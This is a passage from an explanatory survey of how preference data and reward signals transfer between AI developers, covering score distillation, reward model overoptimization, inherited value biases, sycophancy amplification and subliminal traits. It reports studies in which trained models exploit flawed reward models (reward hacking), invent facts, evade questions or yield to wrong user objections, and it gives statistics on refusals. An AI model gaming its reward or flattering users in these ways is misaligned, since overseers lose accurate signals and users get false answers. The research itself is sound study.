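| + practice at predicting the large model's own answers | 79.5% | 61.1% | 80.2% | 62.7% |

On RewardBench, GPT-4o itself scored 82.4% and Qwen3-14B 83.9%. Switching from labels to score differences closed about a fifth of the small model's gap to GPT-4o and a third of its gap to Qwen3-14B. In the next step, which helped about as much or more, the large model changed as little as possible in a rejected answer to make it good, for example replacing `L[0]` with `L[-1]` in an answer about finding the last item of a Python list. The two versions then differed almost only in the error, so the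 small model was less likely to mistake length or style for quality.

These figures are benchmark accuracies, and a copy can score higher than the original by disagreeing with it. On IFBench, which tests whether reward models can tell if an answer follows its instructions, GPT-4o scored 50.8% and the small model trained on its judgments scored 57.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7% of the test. The higher accuracy helps a receiver that wants an accurate grader, but not necessarily a sender that wants its own judgments reproduced.

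The researchers also used the finished reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers. With one common algorithm and set of prompts, its win rate rose from 17.9% with the label-trained reward model to 20.1% with the full method. This comparison measures the resulting policy, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scores.

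Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, compared learning from rankings with learning from probabilities. In their method, a small language model writes four answers to each prompt and a larger one scores them. The small model then learns either the larger one's ranking or the probability of each of the 24 possible rankings. These probabilities are calculated with an extension of Bradley-Terry to longer lists, and they depend on how far apart the scores are. If three answers scored 2, 1 and 0, for example, the ranking from highest to lowest score would have a probability of 49%. If they scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the ranking would be the same, but its probability would be only 22%, not much above the 17% expected by chance.

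The researchers tested the resulting policies, again on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for the length of the answers.

| Training signal | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 27.8% |
| Rankings | 46.1% | 32.7% |
| Probabilities of rankings | 49.6% | 33.6% |

Probabilities did better than rankings, clearly for Gemma and slightly for Llama, but the quality of the scores mattered more than the format. The scores in the table combine how likely the larger model is to write an answer with how likely it is to choose that answer in a multiple-choice question. When the scores used only the first likelihood, Gemma reached 40.4% with rankings and 41.6% with probabilities. So a receiver would do well to find out how the sender's grader produces its scores before deciding how to encode them.

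Both parts of Gu and colleagues' score require the larger model's word-by-word probabilities, which many companies don't reveal to customers. The more recent *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses even more of that access. It combined separate graders for mathematics, code and safety into one reward model that writes a critique before its verdict. For each piece of the critique, the grader for that subject supplies the probability that it would have written the same thing. These probabilities can correct the reasoning along the way, while a score for the verdict alone can't distinguish a sound critique from a lucky guess. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the combined model did about 5% better, in relative terms, than one trained on a mixture of the three subjects with rewards for correct verdicts. Organizations that share only scores can't use this method.

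### What training throws away

Even a receiver with perfect scores may train on only part of the information in them. A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 have an average of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so they become 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Tripling the original scores and adding 10 to each would produce the same three values.

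| Scores | What they might mean | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −1 | An ordinary choice | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 |
| 16, 13, 7 | The same scores, tripled, plus 10 | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 |
| 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 | A trivial choice of wording | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 |
| 20, 10, −10 | A choice between a safe dose and a dangerous one | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 |
| −8, −9, −11 | Three bad answers | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 |
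| −10, −10, −10 | Three equally terrible answers | 0, 0, 0 |

The trivial choice and the serious one can therefore produce updates of the same size. If we treat the normalized scores as fixed rewards and set $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the best answer over the worst by about 11 in every row but the last. Even if the sender took care to convey that the dose matters a thousand times more than the wording, the receiver's model won't learn that from these updates.

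With only two responses in a group, normalization turns any two different scores into 1 and −1, which carry no more information than a preference label. In larger groups, normalization keeps the relative spacing, so scores of 2, 1 and −1 still look different from 2, −0.9 and −1 afterward. When the responses are nearly equal, though, the spacing may be mostly noise. Scores of 7.01, 7.00 and 6.99 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a tiny error by the grader counts as much as a real difference.

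Dividing by the standard deviation helps keep a few prompts with huge scores from dominating training. Graders also often use wider ranges for some topics than for others for no good reason, and dividing corrects for this. But the receiver can instead use a related method called RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the *other* responses in the group from each score and doesn't rescale the result. RLOO turns scores of 2, 1 and −1 into 2, 0.5 and −2.5, and tripling the scores triples the results. It is a better choice when the sender's scores are comparable across prompts and the sender intends the differences in scale to matter.

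### Anchoring scores to fixed standards

Scores are comparable across prompts only if something holds the scale in place. The two thresholds in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* do this, and they determine both the mean $r$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the bell curve that describes judgments of a response. If a share $q_1$ of judgments put the response above the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a share $q_2$ put it above the higher threshold $\tau_2$, then

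$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on a standard bell curve with shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ below them.

The answer in the earlier example, which 84% of reviewers called acceptable and half called good, had a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. A second answer that half call good but only 69% call acceptable has the same mean but a spread of 2. Each answer would win half of the comparisons between them, and the "good" threshold alone can't separate them either. With both thresholds, the receiver can tell the second answer is riskier. A cautious receiver could rank answers by their mean minus one spread, which gives 0 for the first and −1 for the second. The researchers found that ranking answers by such a lower estimate led to better choices, as judged by a separate reward model.

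Adding the thresholds also raised accuracy on RewardBench. With MultiPref data, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 71.7%, a model that estimated a mean and a spread from comparisons alone scored 73.2%, and versions with thresholds scored 78–82%. Using only half of the threshold judgments reduced accuracy only slightly. Some of the gain may have come from knowledge that the human comparisons lacked, because strong reward models and language models made the threshold judgments.

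In these experiments, the researchers also set the thresholds at chosen percentiles of the grader's scores, so "good" meant good compared with the other responses in the dataset. A sender that wants to pass on an absolute standard has to define the thresholds itself, for example by saying that an acceptable medical answer never recommends more than the maximum dose.

### Optimizing a copy

Copying a reward model saves the receiver from paying to use the original every time its model writes an answer, but that model can learn to exploit the copy's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the damage at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human reviewers to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained copies with between 3 million and 3 billion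 parameters on these labels, then optimized answers against each copy and scored those answers with the original.

The original's score rose at first and later fell, even as the copy's score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. When the model wrote $n$ answers and the copy picked its favorite, the change in the original's score followed

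$$R(d) = d(a - b\,d),$$

and with reinforcement learning it followed $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the copy and the method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and by twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger copies and more labels allowed more optimization before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the copies learned almost nothing.

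Ordinary noise explains only part of this. Suppose a copy's score equals the original's score plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same variance. Picking answers that the copy scores highly then selects equally for quality and for lucky errors, so half of the apparent gain is real. The original's score would still rise, but more slowly than the copy's. For it to fall, the copy's errors have to be more systematic, such as overrating answers that are rare at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small exact example in which the copy rates some rare, poor answers highly. Mild optimization raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but under stronger optimization the poor answers dominate and the true reward falls to 0.40.

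Researchers have since found the same pattern beyond the 2022 setup. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model, and that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem but helps less each time. Rubrics don't prevent it either. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training later reached 72%.

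Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the values of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and says nothing about the rest, so the receiver can't do better than pick the best of those. If $K$ is the permitted divergence from the base model and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

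$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't add anything and may exploit the copy's errors. Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons with $p = 1$ raises the largest useful $K$ from 8.7 to 13.3 and the maximum gain by only 24%.

Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter original and copies of up to 4 billion parameters agreed with the rule. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest copies, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the fact that it flattens. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that the base model had already written. Training a policy may give different results, because the trained model can write things the base model practically never would.

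Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train policies, using models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They found that 41% to 66% of the improvement in the copy's score did not show up in the original's. The original's score mostly leveled off instead of collapsing as it had in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on moving away from the base model, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most of their runs. When Gao and colleagues did use the penalty, it had much the same effect as stopping training early, so the two results are consistent. The penalty limits the harm, but a receiver that watches only the copy's score will think its model is improving long after it has stopped.

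Wang and colleagues also compared two copies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both drew on the same pool of comparisons, and each agreed with the original on about 80% of new pairs. To see what the trained models had learned, the researchers asked them simple factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Model | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
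|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen copy | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama copy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen copy | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama copy | 30% | 98% |

Neither copy had learned to check facts. The Qwen copy rewarded confident details, so models trained with it made things up. The Llama copy rewarded signs of diligence, so models trained with it explained how to look up an answer without giving it. The difference may come from the copies' base models, or partly from the amount of data, since the Qwen copy needed only 3,000 pairs to match the accuracy that the Llama copy reached with 20,000. Faults that the copies neither rewarded nor penalized didn't spread in the same way. Both copies gave about the same score to answers that accepted a user's wrong suggestion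 as to answers that didn't, and the models accepted wrong suggestions about as often after training as before.

All the copies in the experiments by Gao, Aouad and Wang and their colleagues learned from labels, so it is still unclear how much better a copy would hold up if it learned from the original's score differences. More precise scores should help with pairs like those in the training data, but they can't correct the copy on kinds of answers that the original never scored. A receiver could not have told from 80% agreement with the original that one copy would teach its model to invent facts and the other to avoid answering.

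## What the receiving model contributes

The two copied reward models in the last experiment learned from the same pool of comparisons but started from different base models, and one rewarded invented facts while the other rewarded evasion. Every receiver builds its reward model and policy from language models that already have tendencies. Training can override those tendencies on questions the sender's labels cover, but the tendencies still determine the answers to other questions.

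### Two points of entry

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on preference labels. The reward model therefore starts with the language model's associations. The policy also starts from a base model, and the usual training objective penalizes it for moving away from that model.

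Suppose the sender's labels don't indicate whether "freedom" or "love" is the better answer to a question about the greatest thing in the world. The receiver's base model outputs "freedom" 75% of the time and "love" 25%. The table shows how often the trained model would output "freedom", depending on what the reward model inherited from its own base model.

| Inherited reward gap | β = 1 | β = 3 |
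|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 in favor of "freedom" | 83% | 93% |
| 0.5 in favor of "love" | 65% | 40% |

A receiver that distrusts its base policy might raise $\beta$ to give the reward more influence. This helps if the reward reflects the sender's judgments, but here it only magnifies the tendencies of a different base model.

### Freedom or love

The best evidence that reward models inherit values comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They used 54 prompts, half of them variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. Because the answers are one word long, a researcher can score every token in the model's vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one)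 and find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without sampling.

For the full set of prompts, the researchers scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to classify language about values. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests the models scored the words as good or bad rather than just favoring familiar ones. The differences between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models were about 0.4 standard deviations.

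In a search over all tokens, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families therefore had more communion than agency words in their top ten, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models.

The other dictionary covers moral concepts, and its results are less clear. When asked for "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as "the best thing" also ranked them higher as "the worst thing", so approval can't be the whole explanation.

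The ten models also differ in size, and their developers didn't all use the same training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the base models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, before any reward training. They found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities the models assign to these words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

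They then worked out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as an implicit reward. The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever use, however. If one model gives a token a chance of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the log ratio is 6.9, but nobody would see a difference in behavior. The researchers therefore weighted the log ratio by the token's average probability:

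$$\frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability and $q$ is Llama's. On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried, with up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

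### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues isolated the base model's influence by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token. When the models were trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork dataset, the gap between their scores was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. The labels reduced the gap by raising Gemma's scores for words like "choice" and Llama's for words like "families", but they didn't close it.

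| Base models | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | About 77,000 | Smaller, but stable |
| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained separately by other researchers | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The number of preference pairs mattered more than their source, and it took roughly 100,000 to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. Qwen favored communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its preference didn't fade at all during training on the Skywork data.

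The result in the last row comes from a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values. The result shows that training on a large dataset doesn't necessarily erase the base model's values, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on 630,000 pairs would leave the same gap.

The experiments have other limits. The training runs tested one prompt with one-word answers, on small models from three families. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer high-scoring answers, though that evidence is preliminary. The experiments also measured reward models but did not train policies on them. The figure of 100,000 applies to general-purpose preference data, which probably contains few comparisons relevant to freedom and love. A sender with a definite view on these could probably convey it with far fewer pairs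 that ask about it directly.

### Where the policy starts

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about policies. The researchers gave models short stories in which someone has to comment on something, such as a friend's cake that deserves one star out of five. The model chose among eight phrases such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model put on being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes values lead to choices in the way a psychological theory of polite speech describes.

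Researchers trained eight policies, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which rewards accuracy and following instructions, made both models more informative, while Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data made both put more weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with either dataset. The base model seemed to matter more than either the dataset or the method.

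The comparison probably understates what preference data can do. Each policy trained on its dataset for only one pass in the preference stage, and the four policies trained by reinforcement learning all used the same reward model, regardless of the dataset. Those four ended up with about the same apparent balance between honesty and kindness, so some differences between base models may disappear with a shared reward and enough training.

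The base policy also determines how much harm a faulty reward does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If the base model does so with probability $p$ on some prompt, training changes that probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over its other answers, and $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. Suppose reviewers slightly prefer to be agreed with, so agreeing answers earn 1 point more than corrections, and $\beta = 1$. A base model that agrees half the time ends up agreeing 73% of the time. One that agrees 10% of the time goes to 23%, and one that agrees 1% of the time goes only to 2.7%. The same labels from the same sender do far more damage to a receiver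 whose model was unsure of its facts.

A receiver that checks only the average reward for agreement can miss the problem. Suppose corrections all score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the rest, which are especially charming, score 5. Agreeing answers then score 0.4 points lower than corrections on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, a base model that agrees half the time would agree slightly less after training. With $\beta = 1$, it would agree 94% of the time, because stronger optimization shifts the model toward the charming answers.

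### Length, style and agreement

Reward models also have biases that are easier to recognize than a preference for freedom. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three came from the same Skywork training pipeline but had different base models, which helps separate the effects of the data from those of the base model.

To measure length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, which averaged about 170 words, and with a padded version of the correct one, which averaged 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often with either version. The oldest model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, which is the familiar bias toward length. Several newer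 models did so less often, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. That could matter a lot to the medical lab, which presumably wants a model to flag uncertainty about a dose.

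The bias toward particular models' writing styles is subtler. For each of 4,800 responses, the researchers measured how likely a given language model was to write it, compared with the median of nine other models. All five reward models' scores correlated with this measure, either positively or negatively. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, enough to account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked responses. Some of this may be legitimate, since a better model's typical answers should score higher. But if a receiver's reward model favors one model family's style, the receiver could end up training its policy to write in that style even though the sender never asked for it.

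For agreement with users, the researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Base model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
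| OpenAssistant | DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Changing the base model from Qwen to Llama, with the same size and pipeline, raised agreement with wrong suggestions by 7 percentage points. Keeping Llama and changing the pipeline from Skywork's to Allen AI's raised it by 27 points. This comparison is rough, partly because each model had its own set of questions, but it suggests that data and training matter more than the base model for this fault.

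Some of these biases are much easier to remove than others. In each model's internal activity, Fein and colleagues found one direction that distinguished long answers from short ones and another that distinguished doubtful answers from confident ones. Removing these directions reduced both biases and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by less than one percentage point. The approach failed for agreement with users because it reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. They consider style similarly hard to isolate.

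### Faults in the data

Researchers can sometimes trace a bias to the preference labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models with different base models but all trained on the Skywork data. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 39% of all pairs of answers, and on more than half of those that tested technical language or vagueness.

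The researchers then looked at 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of the two responses used a list, reviewers had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The preference for lists seems genuine, because human judges shared it in the controlled test too, but the one for jargon looks like an accident that the reward models amplified into a rule.

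Part of that exaggeration comes from how the test works. A reward model that had correctly learned a 54% preference for jargon would score the technical version slightly higher every time if nothing else differed, so counting which response scores higher would show a 100% preference. The effect on the receiver's policy depends on the size of the gap, and a gap of 0.18 does little harm unless $\beta$ is large. But the test can't explain all of the exaggeration, because the exaggerated features correlated positively with reward models' choices (+0.36 on average) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

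Adding training pairs in which the technical or vague response was marked as worse brought the reward models closer to people's judgments on jargon and vagueness. The same approach made them slightly worse on flattery and lists. The improvement shows that data can correct a bias, but not that data caused it, since the base models might already have been biased toward jargon. The clearest way to test whether data caused the bias is to keep the base model fixed and change only the labels.

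### Traits that no single example shows

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) did that with OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterward.

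Nothing in the preference data obviously taught this sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection. Agreement with the user's stance was about equally common in preferred responses (5.9%) and rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. A sender that read the data would reasonably conclude that it discouraged sycophancy.

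The researchers traced most of the effect to the half of the data in which one large model wrote all the preferred responses and one small model wrote all the rejected ones. The large model happened to give in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on that half alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Both runs used the same base model and responses, so the labels must account for the difference. The result held for a second open model, whose rate more than doubled after training on preference data made the same way.

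Filtering had little effect, even when it removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that a leading detection method identified as most responsible. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full increase. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Testing the models that wrote the responses, as well as reading the responses, is still a useful precaution for a receiver. The evidence covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so it's unclear how many other traits are passed on this way.

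This case was an accident, but a selected subset of ordinary preference data, or labels from a biased judge, can pass on traits unrelated to the visible content. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found this effect with a biased judge's labels, though the results were inconsistent across traits.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a method for describing such effects in words before anyone trains on the data. The method searches for a written instruction that would make an existing model favor the preferred responses as strongly as possible. If that instruction is "always compliment the user", the receiver is warned that training might make its model do so.

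The method was tested on two sets of 25,000 preference pairs, one known to make models sycophantic and the other malicious, with three runs on each set for each of five models. A language model then read each recovered instruction and made five guesses about how the trained model's behavior would change, and another checked whether any guess was right. For almost all the models, at least one of the three runs gave an instruction that usually led to a correct guess. On randomly chosen preference data, the instructions were nearly always generic and the success rate was close to zero, so false alarms were rare.

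Individual runs were much less reliable. One instruction recovered from the sycophancy data was to avoid saying anything negative about people. Every guess based on it was right, even though it also included an irrelevant warning about carbs. Another was to answer like an excited friend, and every guess based on it was wrong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions can contain invented details or reflect the biases of the model that writes them, and that nobody fully understands why models can do this. A single instruction can also express much less than training can, so it may capture only a dataset's strongest effects.

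The tests covered only datasets that someone had built to carry a trait. The method may have more trouble with data like OLMo's, where the trait arrived by accident along with many ordinary improvements. A receiver should investigate if the method turns up a worrying trait, but a bland instruction doesn't prove that the data are clean.

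## Adding to the signal and checking what arrived

A sender can write an instruction itself, so the receiver doesn't have to recover one from preference data, as Hu and colleagues did. It can also explain how it grades answers, report several scores instead of one, or show which of its reviewers disagreed. The sender can do all this without sharing its dataset or model weights, though each addition reveals some information.

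| Addition | What it can restore | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | The reasons for a verdict, and values that concern several prompts at once | The sender's stated policy |
| Rubrics | Differences that reviewers tend to miss, such as a wrong dose | How the sender tests particular kinds of answers |
| Separate scores for separate values | How the sender trades one quality against another | The sender's standard for each quality |
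| Records of who chose what | The difference between a divided panel and an undecided one | The views of individual reviewers |

Separate scores probably give away the most, because anyone who collects enough of them can train a copy of the sender's grader. A page of principles gives away much less, and some AI companies already publish theirs.

### Principles need an interpreter

A sentence such as "Treat the two groups alike" can convey something that no label on a single prompt can, which is one reason Flanigan and Si propose asking for priorities directly. But a list of principles rarely settles how to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose the medical lab asks for answers that are complete, brief and open about risks. The thorough headache answer meets the first and third principles and the brief answer meets the second, so a simple majority favors the thorough one. A receiver that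 puts brevity first would choose the brief one, and a language model given all three principles would apply its own weighting.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much room this leaves. For each combination of six language models and three public preference datasets, a model proposed principles that might explain the labels, and the researchers picked 30 that worked well together. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles on only 73% of new comparisons.

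Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed 72% of the time on which response it favored. A single model gave the same answer 81% of the time when it repeated the task, so most of the disagreement between models was ordinary inconsistency, but some came from different interpretations.

More specific wording helped with the first problem. When the researchers discarded weak principles and rewrote vague ones using examples where those principles had failed, agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78%. The majority vote's accuracy in predicting the real labels also rose, from 61% to 65%, about the same as the language model's. Agreement between different models barely changed. A sender could run the same check on its own draft by having several models apply it to test cases, then rewriting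 whatever they applied differently.

Rubrics are even more specific. A criterion such as "States the maximum daily dose" leaves a grader little to interpret and directs attention to an error that a hurried reviewer would miss. But a narrow criterion applies to few prompts. *PReMISE* (2026) gives three examples of rubrics that fail to explain preferences: one with four criteria meant to explain everything, one with twenty criteria that apply to only 3% of prompts, and one with twenty criteria that all measure much the same thing. The receiver's model can also exploit a rubric, as in the medical experiment where the training score kept rising after the true score had begun to fall.

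### Recovering principles from labels

If the sender provides no principles, the receiver can try to work them out. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as finding a list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the original labels. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) similarly derives rubrics by proposing criteria for individual pairs and then compressing them into a small set.

Using the principles that Clifford and colleagues recovered, a language model reproduced 64.5% of new labels, or 65.5% after the rewriting, compared with 50% for guessing. Preference labels are noisy, so even a perfect account of the reviewers' values would get many of them wrong.

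In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a fairer standard by comparing against how well an ordinary reward model predicts the same labels. Their method embeds both responses in a pair, subtracts one embedding from the other, and trains a small network to describe the difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature from examples, for instance "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature affects a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

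Across seven datasets, the features predicted preferences with an average score of 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model scored 0.77, so the readable features captured about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so this result applies to matters of taste and judgment, not to math or code. They also checked the features against a dataset in which some reviewers had explained their choices. One of the pair's active features matched the reviewer's explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

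Some of the recovered preferences contradict each other. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A receiver that mixes the two datasets, as developers often do, trains on conflicting preferences about when to refuse. After Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples in the Chatbot Arena data, a model trained on the relabeled examples did 37% better on safety, with no loss in overall performance.

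The method can also show, before anyone collects labels, which preferences a set of response pairs could reveal. In two of the datasets, people received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they answered at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately different values, and these differed in what they recommended. If the sender cares mainly about the content of the advice, labels on pairs like PRISM's will carry little information about which advice it prefers.

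Recovered principles can be awkward for the sender. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, and few organizations would include that preference in a statement of their values. The receiver should ask whether the sender endorses such a preference before training on it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a method that describes a preference model's main dimensions in words people can edit, which would make it easier to correct preferences the sender rejects.

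### Separate scores and linked reviewers

A single score doesn't show the trade-offs behind it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response 19 scores for qualities such as correctness, honesty and verbosity. A small network weights the scores according to the prompt, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a math problem. An organization that received all 19 scores could choose its own weights, for example to favor brevity in a voice assistant.

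ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the RewardBench benchmark, while a Bradley-Terry model with the same Llama 3 base scored 83.6. Keeping the scores separate may not explain the whole gain, since ArmoRM also learned from about 585,000 rated examples. Those ratings show how large the differences between answers are, which preference labels don't.

The names of ArmoRM's 19 scores don't precisely describe what the scores measure. Two are for helpfulness, one learned from the ratings of 200 people in the United States and the other from GPT-4's ratings under different instructions. Most of the scores also rise with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each before combining them.

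Records of who made each choice also make it possible to adjust a model to individual users. With just a few examples from each reviewer, Movva and colleagues estimated how much that person cared about particular features, which improved their predictions of the person's other choices. They could also limit the adjustment to harmless features, such as the use of paragraphs or bullet points, so that a model wouldn't learn to echo each user's politics. None of this is possible unless the records show which choices came from the same person. A sender can replace names with codes, but a long enough list of someone's opinions may still identify them, so the sender should ask reviewers for permission before sharing these records.

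### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Once the receiver has a reward function, the two organizations can compare it with the sender's. Simply subtracting one from the other won't do, because a harmless constant or a change of scale would look like a huge error. In 2020 Adam Gleave and others proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which removes such differences first. For single answers, this means subtracting each prompt's average reward. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

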